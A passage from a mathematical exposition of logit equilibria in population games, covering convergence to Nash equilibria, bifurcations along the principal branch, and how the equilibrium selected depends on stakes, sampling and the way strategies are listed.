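For small y the left-hand side is about −ln y. If y fell as fast as 1/β, the right-hand side would stay bounded while the left-hand side grew, so y must fall more slowly. They balance when y is about ln(βc)/(βc). This leading term is accurate only at extreme intensities. With c = 1 and β = 10 it gives 0.230, while the exact share is 0.163. A closer approximation is W(βc)/(βc), which gives 0.175, where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z)e^(W(z)) = z.

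The table shows the exact distance between the Nash equilibrium and the nearby logit equilibrium, in terms of one strategy's share.

| β | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (all use standard 1, Δ = 1) | 0.0075 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Mixed (Hawk–Dove) | 0.0438 | 0.0243 | 0.0129 | 0.0066 |
| Weak dominance (c = 1) | 0.2355 | 0.1634 | 0.1064 | 0.0662 |

The slow rate also occurs in games with a single equilibrium. In one of Cianfanelli and Como's examples, two populations of size 1 choose among three facilities. For population 1, the cost of facility 1 equals its total number of users from both populations, while facility 2 costs 1 and facility 3 costs 2. For population 2, the cost of facility 2 equals its total number of users, while facility 3 costs 1 and facility 1 costs 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, population 1 uses facility 1 and population 2 uses facility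 2. Each population then has a cost of 1, the same as at its next-best facility. At β = 100, an intensity that they use in a simulation, the solution of the logit conditions still has 3.4 per cent of population 1 and 6.1 per cent of population 2 using other facilities.

### Strict and regular equilibria

These rates assume a nearby logit equilibrium. Cianfanelli and Como prove that every strict equilibrium has one for each sufficiently low noise level η = 1/β. Their Theorem 1, which covers any number of populations and nonlinear payoffs, shows that these logit equilibria form a differentiable curve starting at the strict equilibrium, and that all of them are stable in continuous time.

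The proof starts with the set of states in which at least a share 1 − ε of each population plays its equilibrium strategy. If ε is small, that strategy is strictly best in all these states. At low enough noise, revisers choose it with probability at least 1 − ε, so the choice rule maps the set into itself. Brouwer's theorem implies that the rule has a fixed point there.

The proof that the fixed points form a curve extends the choice rule to η = 0 by giving it the constant value x*, the strict equilibrium. The extended rule F(x, η) is continuously differentiable because exp(−Δ/η) and its derivatives vanish as η goes to 0. At η = 0 the rule does not depend on x, so the derivative of F(x, η) − x with respect to x is minus the identity matrix. This matrix is invertible, so the implicit function theorem gives a unique differentiable curve of solutions through x*. For small η, the derivative along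 the curve stays close to minus the identity, so all its eigenvalues have negative real parts and these equilibria are stable in continuous time.

The theorem does not specify how low the noise must be. In the standards game, a logit equilibrium near universal use of standard 1 exists only when β exceeds 3.11.

A similar argument works for every regular equilibrium when payoffs have the form π(x) = Ax. Taking logarithms turns the logit condition into

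πᵢ(x) − η ln xᵢ = C for every strategy i,

where C is a common constant. At η = 0 the equations for the used strategies say that they all earn the same. Regularity means that this linear system has a unique solution, and the implicit function theorem extends that solution to small positive η. The shares of used strategies move by an amount of order 1/β. An unused strategy gets the share exp(−β(C − πᵢ)), which is exponentially small because it earns less than C in the limit. Logit equilibria thus approach the mixed equilibrium of the standards game too, even though it is unstable.

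For two-strategy games, Gavin and colleagues give a theorem that the logit equilibria converge to the full set of Nash equilibria, excluding games in which the payoff difference is the same in every state. Of these games, only those with zero difference need to be excluded, because every state is then a Nash equilibrium but the logit equilibrium is the uniform state at every β. If the difference is a non-zero constant, the result still holds, since the better strategy's share tends to 1, its value in the only Nash equilibrium.

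The theorem can also fail under the usual definition of Nash equilibrium, which allows ties. It relies on a stricter definition, under which a state where everyone plays strategy 2 is a Nash equilibrium only if strategy 2 earns strictly more there. For example, in the variant of the standards game where standard 2 always earns zero, everyone using standard 2 is a Nash equilibrium in the usual sense. But standard 1 earns more whenever anyone uses it, so more than half of the population uses it in every logit equilibrium with β > 0.

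### Choosing among a continuum of equilibria

Many games with ties have a line of Nash equilibria. Suppose drivers cross one of two identical bridges and then take one of two identical roads, with delays that grow with use. In a Nash equilibrium, half of the drivers use each bridge and half use each road, but the split among the four routes can vary. All drivers from the north bridge might take the left road and all others the right road, or each route might carry a quarter of the traffic.

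Only the even split over routes is a limit of logit equilibria. The reason applies to every single-population game whose payoff differences are the slopes of a single concave function Φ, called a potential. The Nash equilibria of such a game maximise Φ, while its logit equilibrium maximises Φ + H/β, where H is entropy. If y is any Nash equilibrium and x is the logit equilibrium, then Φ(y) ≥ Φ(x) but Φ(x) + H(x)/β ≥ Φ(y) + H(y)/β, so H(x) ≥ H(y). The population therefore approaches the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy as β → ∞.

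*Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (Kets and Voorneveld, 2007) studies the minority game, a case without a concave potential. An odd number of players choose between two options, A and B, and prefer the one that fewer people choose. In one equilibrium of the three-player game, everyone picks each option with probability 1/2. In others, Ann always picks A, Bob always picks B and Carol picks A with any probability, since she ends up in the majority either way. Of this continuum, only the equilibria in which Carol picks A with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 are limits of logit equilibria.

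If Carol keeps using both options, Ann and Bob would each lose by switching, so their mistakes become exponentially rare as β grows. Carol's payoff difference is the difference between Ann's and Bob's probabilities of a mistake. It goes to 0 even when multiplied by β, so Carol's probability of picking each option tends to 1/2. Carol can also become nearly certain to pick one option, say A. She then almost always joins Ann, and Ann's loss from a mistake also goes to 0. The probabilities that Ann and Carol pick B can both follow the weak-dominance equation above with c = 1, so they fall only like ln(β)/β.

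### Weakly dominated strategies and trembling hands

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection keeps only those Nash equilibria in which each player's strategy remains a best response under at least one pattern of very rare mistakes by the others. It excludes equilibria in which anyone plays a weakly dominated strategy, because a small risk of the wrong move by others is enough to make that strategy inferior. The limits of logit equilibria need not be trembling-hand perfect, even though players in a logit equilibrium make mistakes all the time. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, report examples by McKelvey and Palfrey in which a weakly dominated action keeps a positive probability in the limit.

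A small game from Velez and Brown shows why. Player 1 chooses between Safe, which always pays 2, and Risky, which pays 2 if player 2 plays Left and 0 if player 2 plays Right. Left pays player 2 more than Right does, by 1 against Safe and by 3 against Risky. Player 2 therefore plays Left in every Nash equilibrium, which leaves player 1 indifferent, but only the equilibrium in which player 1 plays Safe is perfect.

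Let s be the probability of Safe and q the probability of Right. The logit conditions are

ln(s/(1−s)) = 2βq and ln((1−q)/q) = β(3 − 2s).

By the second condition, q falls exponentially, so 2βq goes to 0 and s goes to 1/2. The probability of Safe is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.567 at β = 1 and 0.5001 at β = 5. Player 1 becomes more sensitive to the danger of Right as β grows, but the danger shrinks faster than the sensitivity grows. In the earlier weak-dominance example, the weakly dominated strategy earns less only against agents who still play it. Their share falls so slowly that β times the share grows without bound, and the strategy dies out.

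The logit rule gives every strategy positive probability, so a weakly dominated strategy earns strictly less than the strategy that dominates it. For β > 0, the dominated strategy therefore always has the smaller share, and no sequence of logit equilibria can approach a state in which everyone plays it.

Velez and Brown study which Nash equilibria behaviour can approach, assuming only this kind of ordering. They call behaviour weakly payoff monotone if a player uses one action more often than another only when it earns more. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that such behaviour can approach. They prove that the empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular quantal response equilibria as players come to maximise their payoffs. A quantal response equilibrium is regular if its response function gives every action positive probability, varies continuously with payoffs, makes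 an action more likely as its own payoff rises, and gives better actions higher probability than worse ones.

In the Safe–Risky game, every equilibrium with s ≥ 1/2 is an empirical equilibrium. When both players have the same β, logit play approaches s = 1/2, the lower end of this range. It can approach the other equilibria only if the players' intensities differ greatly. For example, if player 2 has β = 5, player 1 needs an intensity of about 444 to play Safe with probability 0.9.

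With three actions the logit restriction can matter more. In another of Velez and Brown's games, two players each choose High, Low or Bad. Both get 1 if both play High and 0 if they play any other combination of High and Low. If either plays Bad, both lose 7, or 7 + c if the other plays High. Both playing Low is an equilibrium, and for c > 1 it is an empirical equilibrium, because fear of Bad can keep players away from High. Logit players never approach it, however large c is. Near that equilibrium the probability of Bad is about e^(−7β), so the penalty c lowers the log-odds of High against Low by only about βc e^(−7β), which goes to 0 as β grows. High then becomes at least about as likely as Low, which contradicts the assumption that players nearly always play Low. Velez and Brown show that such equilibria exist whenever some player has three or more actions, and that a broad class of payoff-shock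 models, including the logit, cannot approach them.

Finding a perfect equilibrium requires altering the game as well as reducing the noise. In *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium*, Chen and Dang (2020) apply the logit rule to a perturbed game and construct a smooth path that ends at a perfect equilibrium.

### Agents who see only a sample

So far, agents have known the payoffs in the current state exactly. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) instead assumes that a revising agent observes k randomly drawn members of the population, treats the strategy shares in this sample as the population state, and applies the logit rule to the resulting payoffs. A sampling logit equilibrium is a state that this procedure reproduces on average.

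If β is fixed and k grows, the procedure approaches the ordinary logit rule. But if k is fixed and β grows, even a strict equilibrium can drop out of the set of limits. Take the standards game with k = 1. An agent who sees a user of standard 1 believes that the payoffs are 1 and 0. One who sees a user of standard 2 believes that they are 0 and 2. The equilibrium condition is linear in x₁, and its only solution is

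x₁ = σ(−2β)/(σ(−β) + σ(−2β)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For large β this is about e^(−β), so the population approaches universal use of standard 2. Universal use of standard 1 is still a strict equilibrium of the game, but no sampling logit equilibrium lies near it. Osawa proves that with k = 1 every population game has a single, globally attracting equilibrium. When k = 1, the average choice is a weighted average of n fixed lists of probabilities, as in a Markov chain that can move from any state to any other.

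At k = 2 the outcome in the standards game is the same. Suppose a small share y of the population uses standard 2 and the rest use standard 1. About 2y of the revisers see one user of each standard. They estimate a payoff of 0.5 for standard 1 and 1 for standard 2, and at high intensity nearly all of them choose standard 2. Under full revision, its share roughly doubles each period. At k = 3, a sample with one user of standard 2 gives a tie, and the share still grows by about half each period. From k = 4 on, a sample with one user of standard 2 gives it a lower estimated payoff than standard 1, and both strict equilibria are limits again.

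Osawa's general result is that a two-action coordination game has a unique sampling logit equilibrium at every positive noise level if one action is 1/k-dominant, meaning that it is best whenever at least a share 1/k of the population plays it. As the noise vanishes, this equilibrium converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone plays the action that does better against an evenly split population.

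For large samples, Osawa approximates the sampling equilibrium by an ordinary logit equilibrium with adjusted payoffs. One adjustment, the variance premium, favours actions whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the others. With two actions, it favours the one that agents choose less often. The logit curve is convex below one half, so an error in that action's favour raises its probability by more than an equal error against it lowers it. If payoffs are nonlinear, a second adjustment corrects for the difference between the payoff at the average sample and the average payoff over samples.

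The approximation requires sampling error to be small relative to logit noise, and this is harder to satisfy at high intensity. In the Hawk–Dove game near equilibrium, the estimated payoff difference has a standard deviation of 1.73/√k. At β = 10 the noise level is 0.1, and sampling error matches it at k = 300. Osawa also treats the case in which sampling error and logit noise shrink together, with √k/β tending to a positive constant. In games with linear payoffs, the equilibrium near a fully mixed Nash equilibrium then approaches it at the rate 1/√k. An error of this order remains even if agents respond perfectly to their samples. With k = 100, about 28 per cent of them would play Hawk instead of 25.

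### Continuous strategy sets

Prices, efforts and bids can take any value in a range. The logit rule then specifies a density over strategies s,

f(s) = exp(βπ(s)) / ∫ exp(βπ(r)) dr,

and in equilibrium the payoffs π(s) depend on f itself. Concentration around a best response is slower than with a finite list of strategies, since there are always alternatives that are almost as good. If the payoff has a smooth interior peak and falls off like κ(s − s*)²/2, the density is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√(βκ). Cutting this spread to a tenth takes a hundred times the intensity.

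Strict equilibria of finite games can also stop having logit equilibria near them when the strategy set becomes continuous. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort, with 0 < c < 1. Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, because working harder than the other agent reduces the payoff by c per unit of effort, and working less reduces it by 1 − c per unit.

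Let F(s) be the share of agents with effort below s. A small increase in effort pays off only if the partner works harder, so π′(s) = 1 − F(s) − c. Since the logit density satisfies f′ = βπ′f, integration gives

f(s) = f(0) + βF(s)(1 − c − F(s)/2).

If c < 1/2, the last bracket is at least 1/2 − c, so f is at least β(1/2 − c)F. Because f is the slope of F and F(1) = 1, it follows that

F(s) ≤ exp(−β(1/2 − c)(1 − s)).

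For every s below 1 this goes to 0 as β grows, and the whole population approaches maximum effort. At c = 0.4 and β = 100, at most 0.7 per cent of agents choose less than half the maximum. By symmetry, effort falls to zero if c > 1/2. At c = 1/2 the density is symmetric and concentrates at the midpoint, so in all three cases the logit limit selects one equilibrium from the continuum.

If agents can choose only multiples of 0.1, however, all eleven common effort levels are strict equilibria, and by Cianfanelli and Como's theorem each has a logit equilibrium near it at high enough β. At c = 0.4, agents at an intermediate level lose only Δ = 0.04 by moving up one step, so exp(−βΔ) is still 0.37 at β = 25. A finer grid makes Δ smaller and raises the required β in proportion.

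## The path between the limits and the equilibrium it selects

At low intensity a population game has a single logit equilibrium, near the uniform state. At high intensity it has one near every regular Nash equilibrium. As β varies between these limits, the equilibria form curves. The curve that starts at the uniform state at β = 0 is the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game this branch leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, so following it is a way to select one when a game has several.

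### How an equilibrium moves with β

A logit equilibrium satisfies x = softmax(βAx). When β rises, agents respond more strongly to the payoffs they face, and the resulting change in x alters those payoffs. Differentiating both sides with respect to β gives one term for each effect:

dx/dβ = Σπ(x) + βΣA dx/dβ.

Here Σ, without an index, is the matrix Diag(x) − xxᵀ, the softmax derivative from the low-intensity section. Solving for dx/dβ gives the path equation,

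dx/dβ = (I − βΣA)⁻¹ Σπ(x).

Entry i of Σπ(x) is xᵢ times the difference between πᵢ(x) and the population's average payoff. This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, the standard model of imitation. If payoffs are constant, there is no feedback, and the logit equilibrium follows the solution of the replicator equation that starts from the uniform state, with β in place of time.

The inverse matrix adds the feedback. In the standards game (π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = 2x₂) at β = 1, the share of standard 1 is 0.196 and the direct effect of raising β is −0.222 per unit. But each user who switches to standard 2 makes standard 1 worse and standard 2 better. This feedback multiplies the direct effect by 1/(1 − 0.472), for a total effect of −0.422 per unit.

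The eigenvalues λ of βΣA, the derivative of softmax(βπ(x)), determine stability. At an equilibrium where no λ equals 1, I − βΣA is invertible, so the implicit function theorem gives exactly one curve of equilibria through that point. A curve can therefore turn back or meet another only where some λ equals 1.

### A pitchfork and a fold

Suppose that the two standards are equally good, so that π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = x₂. Let d = x₁ − x₂ be the lead of standard 1, which is also its payoff advantage. The logit condition becomes

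d = tanh(βd/2).

The function tanh is S-shaped with slope 1 at zero, so the right-hand side has slope β/2 there and flattens further out. The only solution is d = 0 if β ≤ 2, but if β > 2 there are two more, one on each side of zero. When β is just above 2, these are close to ±√(1.5(β − 2)). Because of the square root, they move away from zero quickly, and at β = 2.1 the popular standard already has 68.5 per cent of users.

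The even split is an equilibrium at every β, but its λ is β/2, so it is unstable for every revision share when β > 2. Plotted against β, the equilibria form a three-pronged fork, which gives the pitchfork bifurcation its name. Since ‖CAC‖ = 1, this is the symmetric game that rules out a constant above 2 in the contraction condition.

In the standards game, standard 2 is twice as good, and the picture changes. Solving the logit condition for β instead of x₁ gives

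β = ln(x₁/(1−x₁))/(3x₁ − 2).

This formula gives the intensity at which any chosen share is an equilibrium. As x₁ falls from 1/2 to 0, β rises from 0 to infinity, and these states form the principal branch. Between 1/2 and 2/3 the formula gives negative values, so no equilibrium lies there. Between 2/3 and 1 it gives positive values, with a minimum of 3.113 at x₁ = 0.878. At that intensity two equilibria appear together in a fold (saddle-node) bifurcation, far from the principal branch. As β grows, the upper equilibrium approaches the state where everyone uses standard 1, and the lower one approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium.

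| β | x₁, equally good standards | x₁, standards game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.500, 0.929 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.021, 0.500, 0.979 | 0.0003, 0.765, 0.976 |

When there is a fold, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on its history. If nearly everyone uses standard 1 and β slowly declines, most users stay with it until β drops below 3.113. Then the share of standard 1 falls from about 88 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Raising β again does not reverse the fall, because the equilibrium near universal use of standard 2 remains stable.

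A pitchfork occurs only when the two standards are exactly balanced. If standard 2 is 10 per cent better than standard 1, the principal branch runs continuously to standard 2, and the other two equilibria appear in a fold at β = 2.29. In catastrophe theory, the study of how equilibria appear and vanish as parameters change, this arrangement is called a cusp. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, write its standard form as x³ = u₁x + u₂. Near the pitchfork, u₁ corresponds to β − 2, u₂ to the advantage of one standard over the other, and x to the lead d.

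Such jumps can occur even when the set of equilibria is smooth. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) proves that at a fixed intensity, all pairs of a payoff function and one of its logit equilibria form a smooth surface. This surface lies above the space of payoff functions, and the number of equilibria changes where it folds over.

### Counting equilibria with two strategies

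Gavin and colleagues count the equilibria of every two-strategy game with linear payoffs. Let x be the share of strategy 1 and g(x) its payoff advantage, which runs in a straight line from g(0) to g(1) with slope m = g(1) − g(0). If k = −βm and r = exp(βg(0)), the logit condition rearranges to

kx e^(kx) + r·kx = kr.

With kx as the unknown, this equation defines the r-Lambert function, so for k ≠ 0 the equilibria are x = W_r(kr)/k. The function has one, two or three values, depending on r and kr.

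There is one equilibrium at every β if one strategy dominates the other, or if each strategy does better when it is rare, as in the Hawk–Dove game. Coordination games have one equilibrium below a critical intensity, two at it and three above it. The critical intensity follows from λ = 1. With two strategies λ = βm·x(1−x), so a fold must occur at

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 4/(βm)),

and substituting this into the logit condition determines β. Since x(1−x) is at most 1/4, no game with βm < 4 can have a fold.

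By Gavin and colleagues' theorem, the bifurcation in coordination games is a pitchfork only if g(1) = −g(0). In every other coordination game, the theorem gives two equilibria at the critical intensity, which indicates a fold. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the bifurcation in coordination games as a pitchfork.

Their simulations also suggest that each equilibrium approaches its Nash equilibrium monotonically, which they leave to future work. The path equation proves it. With two strategies it reads

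dx/dβ = x(1−x)g(x)/(1−λ).

Along a curve of equilibria, x can change direction only where λ = 1 or g(x) = 0. If g(x) = 0 at a logit equilibrium, then x = 1/2, and the equilibrium stays at this even split. On every other stretch between bifurcations, x therefore moves in one direction.

### One population and two players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection dominates cooperation, so Gavin and colleagues find one logit equilibrium at every intensity. Harris, McCallum and Harre (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, find several equilibria at finite intensities. Both results are correct, because the first is for one population whose members meet each other and the second is for two separate players who may behave differently.

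Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets −0.1. At β = 5, the one-population equilibrium has 13.9 per cent cooperators. Two players have an equilibrium in which both cooperate with that probability, and two more in which one player cooperates with probability 0.030 and the other with probability 0.313.

The unequal equilibria exist because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 0.1 against a defector. The first player's opponent cooperates fairly often, so the first player has much to gain from defecting and nearly always does. The second player's opponent almost always defects, so the second player loses little by cooperating and often does so by mistake. In a single population every agent faces the same mix of opponents, so this division of roles cannot arise.

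In this game the unequal pair splits off from the equal equilibrium at β ≈ 3.71 and rejoins it at β ≈ 29.8. Harris and colleagues call such a pair of opposed pitchforks a "pleated loop". At higher intensities only one equilibrium remains, and it approaches mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium. A single population in which everyone revises at once can also alternate between the two unequal probabilities, x and y, because they satisfy x = F(y) and y = F(x), where F is the population's full-revision map.

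In other games the extra equilibria persist. Harré and colleagues analyse Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they each get 0, and if neither does they each get −10. Harré and colleagues give each driver a separate intensity and show that the curves of equilibria can turn or split only where the slopes of the two response functions have a product of 1. With equal intensities this happens at β ≈ 0.49. Above it there are three equilibria, and two of them approach the outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. When a single population plays Chicken, there is only one equilibrium at every β.

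### Following the principal branch

Zhang (2012) proves in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* that, for a wide family of choice rules, the branch selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. For almost all payoffs, the pairs (β, x) in which x is an equilibrium at intensity β form smooth curves that never cross, because a crossing requires a coincidence that nearly any small change in payoffs destroys. The curve from the uniform state must continue to infinite β, where its limit is a Nash equilibrium, because it cannot end at a finite β, return to β = 0 or close on itself. Every other curve is a closed loop or has both ends at infinity, so additional equilibria come in pairs.

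Games with identical players are among the exceptions, as the pitchfork in Chicken shows. For these games, Zhang follows only the states in which all players behave alike, and proves that this version of the branch selects a single equilibrium in almost all of them. This version is the appropriate one for a single population.

The branch can turn back, so following it differs from slowly raising β. Suppose that a new product gives each user a payoff of x₁, the share of the population that uses it, while 19 old products each give 0.04. At β = 0 the new product has a share of 0.05, which makes it slightly better than the others. Along the branch, β rises to 12.63 as the share grows to 0.087, falls back to 5.69 as the share grows to 0.77, and then rises without limit as the share approaches 1. If β instead increased slowly, the share would jump from under 9 per cent to over 99.9 per cent once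 β passed 12.63. In this game the jump lands on another part of the same branch, but in other games it could land on a different curve.

At a turning point dx/dβ is infinite, so a program that advances β in small steps fails there. Theodore Turocy developed a procedure, used in the free software package Gambit, that advances along the length of the curve and treats β as another unknown. It predicts the next point from the differential equation of the branch, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. Each step can be up to 10 per cent longer than the last if the correction converges quickly, or up to 10 per cent shorter if it converges slowly. By default, the first step has length 0.03 and tracing stops when β reaches one million.

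### Risk dominance in symmetric games

In a coordination game with one population and two strategies, the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose strategy 1 does better against an even split. At x₁ = 1/2 the odds are even but strategy 1 earns more, so the odds relation fails at every β > 0. The branch therefore moves towards strategy 1 at first and never returns to the even split, so it leads to the only Nash equilibrium on that side, where everyone uses strategy 1.

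This outcome need not be the best one for the population. In a Stag Hunt, hunting stag gives a payoff of 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 3. Everyone would be better off if all hunted stag, but when only half the population does, hunting stag gives an average of 2, so the branch leads to hare.

The argument depends on where the branch starts. Under the weighted logit rule that Park and Leonard study, the branch starts at the weights instead of the even split. In the standards game, it leads to standard 1 whenever the weight on standard 1 exceeds 2/3, which is that standard's share in the mixed equilibrium. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses a logit-based path that the user can start from any plan in which every action has positive probability.

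With three or more strategies, comparing pairs is not enough. Zhang gives an example with the payoff matrix

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Zhang's calculation with Gambit shows the branch leading to strategy 2, even though strategy 1 risk-dominates each of the others when only the two are available and is the best response whenever at least half the population plays it. Strategy 3 does best against the uniform state, so it gains users at low intensity, which helps strategy 2 more than strategy 1. Strategy 1 then declines, leaving mainly strategies 2 and 3, and strategy 2 risk-dominates strategy 3. Strategy 2 catches up with strategy 3 at β = 0.578, where the equilibrium shares of strategies 1, 2 and 3 are exactly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

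Zhang proves a sufficient condition for ruling out such detours. In a coordination game, the branch leads to a given strategy if that strategy is the only best response whenever no other strategy is more common. The strategy then has the largest share at low intensity. To lose its lead later, it would first have to tie with another strategy, but two strategies with equal shares at a logit equilibrium must earn the same payoff, which the condition rules out.

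### Players with unequal stakes

Now suppose two different players can coordinate on outcome 1, which gives them payoffs a₁ and b₁, or outcome 2, which gives them a₂ and b₂. Both get zero if they fail to coordinate. Outcome 1 is risk-dominant if a₁b₁ > a₂b₂. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that the principal branch does not always lead to the risk-dominant outcome. Turocy had claimed that it always does, but Zhang found an error in the proof.

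Suppose that outcome 1 gives the two players payoffs of 32 and 1, and outcome 2 gives them 8 and 9. The products of the payoffs are 32 and 72, so outcome 2 is risk-dominant, but the branch leads to outcome 1. The table gives each player's probability of choosing option 1.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.969 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Player 2 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.543 | 0.622 | 0.731 |

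Player 1 has more at stake and so responds strongly at a low β, while player 2's choices are still nearly random. Player 2 initially leans towards option 2, but once player 1 chooses option 1 most of the time, player 2 does better by choosing it too.

Zhang's analysis makes the role of the stakes precise. Let p = b₂/(b₁ + b₂) and q = a₂/(a₁ + a₂) be the probabilities of option 1 for players 1 and 2 in the mixed equilibrium, and let c = (b₁ + b₂)/(a₁ + a₂) be the ratio of their stakes. If c = 1, the branch leads to the risk-dominant outcome. If p and q are both below 1/2, it leads to outcome 1 whatever the stakes. In the remaining cases the boundary between the two selections is approximately

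q = 1/2 − √c (p − 1/2).

In the example, p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and c = 0.25. The boundary is at q = 0.3, and outcome 1 is selected when q is below it. Zhang compares six choice rules and finds that the shape of the noise changes the boundary only slightly.

The boundary is exact for one of them, John Harsanyi's logarithmic game, in which players maximise expected payoff plus a multiple of the sum of the logarithms of their choice probabilities. The logit rule uses entropy instead of this sum. In Harsanyi's game, the branch leads to outcome 1 if √a₁ + √b₁ > √a₂ + √b₂. In the example the sums are 6.66 and 5.83. In *Equilibrium Selection*, Hofbauer obtains the same condition by following the rest points of the replicator equation with random mutation as the mutation rate falls to zero.

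This sensitivity to stakes is a difficulty for the selection method. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 100 changes neither the Nash equilibria nor which one is risk-dominant, but if both players have the same β, it moves the selection from outcome 1 to outcome 2. Giving player 2 an intensity 100 times as high would have the same effect. The method therefore requires a way to compare the two players' payoffs, or their noise. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) reports a related effect for learning players who vary their noise over time. When two players prefer different outcomes, the result depends on how much noise each adds and when.

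Play along the branch can also differ from play at its endpoint, so moderate intensities can be a misleading guide to the limit. Zhang and Hofbauer apply the method to a game in which one player can pay to help another, who can pay to punish a refusal. Let helping and punishing each cost 1. By Zhang's approximation, the branch leads to an equilibrium with help if the fine exceeds about 4. With a fine of exactly 4, it leads to no help and no punishment, but the probability of helping first rises to 70 per cent near β = 1.75 and is back to 50 per cent at β = 2.2.

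### Duplicated and dominated strategies

Which equilibrium the path selects depends, like the uniform state, on how the modeller lists the strategies. Suppose standard 1 in the standards game is available under three brand names that all users regard as the same standard. At β = 0 its total share is then 3/4 instead of 1/2. This is above 2/3, so standard 1 has the higher payoff from the start, and the principal branch leads to standard 1 instead of standard 2.

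*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) shows that duplicating an option that no Nash equilibrium uses can also change which equilibrium the branch leads to. In its example, two players get 90 cents each if both choose Low, 180 each if both choose High and nothing if they differ. Player 2 can also opt out for a safe 40 cents, in which case player 1 gets 160 for Low and nothing for High. The branch leads to High in this game, but to Low if player 2 has two identical ways to opt out. Player 2 then opts out more often at low intensity, which makes Low attractive to player 1.

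The added strategy does not have to be a duplicate. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, reports that in two-person symmetric games, adding one strictly dominated strategy can make any strict equilibrium the selected one. In a small example from the 2012 thesis, strategy 1 earns 5 against itself and 2 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 1 and 4, and the branch leads to strategy 1. The example then adds a third strategy that earns 0, 2 and 6 against strategies 1, 2 and 3. Against strategy 3, strategy 1 earns 0 and strategy 2 earns 7, so strategy 2 strictly dominates strategy 3. The branch now leads to strategy 2. Strategies 1 and 3 can never have equal shares at positive β, because strategy 3 would then earn more. Strategy 1 therefore stays behind strategy 3 along the whole branch, and since strategy 3 dies out, strategy 1 does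 too.

Hilbe proves that no smooth method can avoid the problem. Suppose a method scores player 1's strategies from the payoff matrix alone, and duplicating one of player 2's strategies never changes the scores. Take three identical copies of a column and slightly raise one of player 1's payoffs in either one copy or two. Both resulting matrices contain the same two distinct columns, so the scores must be the same. But if scores depend smoothly on payoffs, the effect of a small change in two copies is the sum of the effects of changing each copy separately, so each of those effects must be zero. The scores then do not depend on player 1's payoffs at all, and the method cannot even rule out a strictly dominated strategy as best.

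One reply is that people are sensitive to framing too. Hilbe cites experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which an outside option that no equilibrium uses strongly affected coordination. Zhang cites earlier experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues with a similar result for dominated strategies. These experiments support the logit model as a description of behaviour in a laboratory, where the instructions fix the list of options. They support the selection method less well, as Hilbe points out, because a modeller in the field has to choose the list and can thereby choose the result.

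Built-in weights partly solve this problem. If the copies of a strategy split its original weight, duplication does not change their total share at any β. This does not contradict Hilbe's theorem, because the weights are information that the payoff matrix does not contain. But someone still has to decide which strategies count as copies and what weight to give each group.

### Games with one curve

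These choices about how to follow a branch are unnecessary if all logit equilibria lie on a single smooth curve. Cianfanelli and Como prove (Theorem 3) that they do in monotone separable games, the class from the low-intensity section in which payoffs add up over components, such as the stages of a trip. Such a game has only one logit equilibrium for each β, and as β varies, this equilibrium follows a differentiable curve from the uniform state to a Nash equilibrium.

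The proof tracks the number of agents using each component instead of the number choosing each action. Because payoffs add across stages, logit choice probabilities multiply, so an agent's choice at one stage is independent of the choice at the next. Each stage therefore has its own differential equation. If a component gains users, its payoff cannot rise, so revising agents move towards the other components at that stage or do not respond. As a result, the sum of the absolute differences between any two distributions of agents across components shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), whatever the noise. The same inequalities make the derivative matrix invertible at every β, which rules out fold and pitchfork bifurcations.

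The curve can still select among many Nash equilibria. In one of Cianfanelli and Como's examples, two groups of drivers, each of size 1, choose between two roads at each of two stages. In every Nash equilibrium, the first group takes the first road at both stages, and a quarter of the second group takes the first road at each stage. The equilibria differ in the share of the second group that takes the first road at both stages, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4. Under the logit rule the two choices are independent, so this share approaches 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 as β grows.

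## When the limiting equilibrium is stable in discrete time

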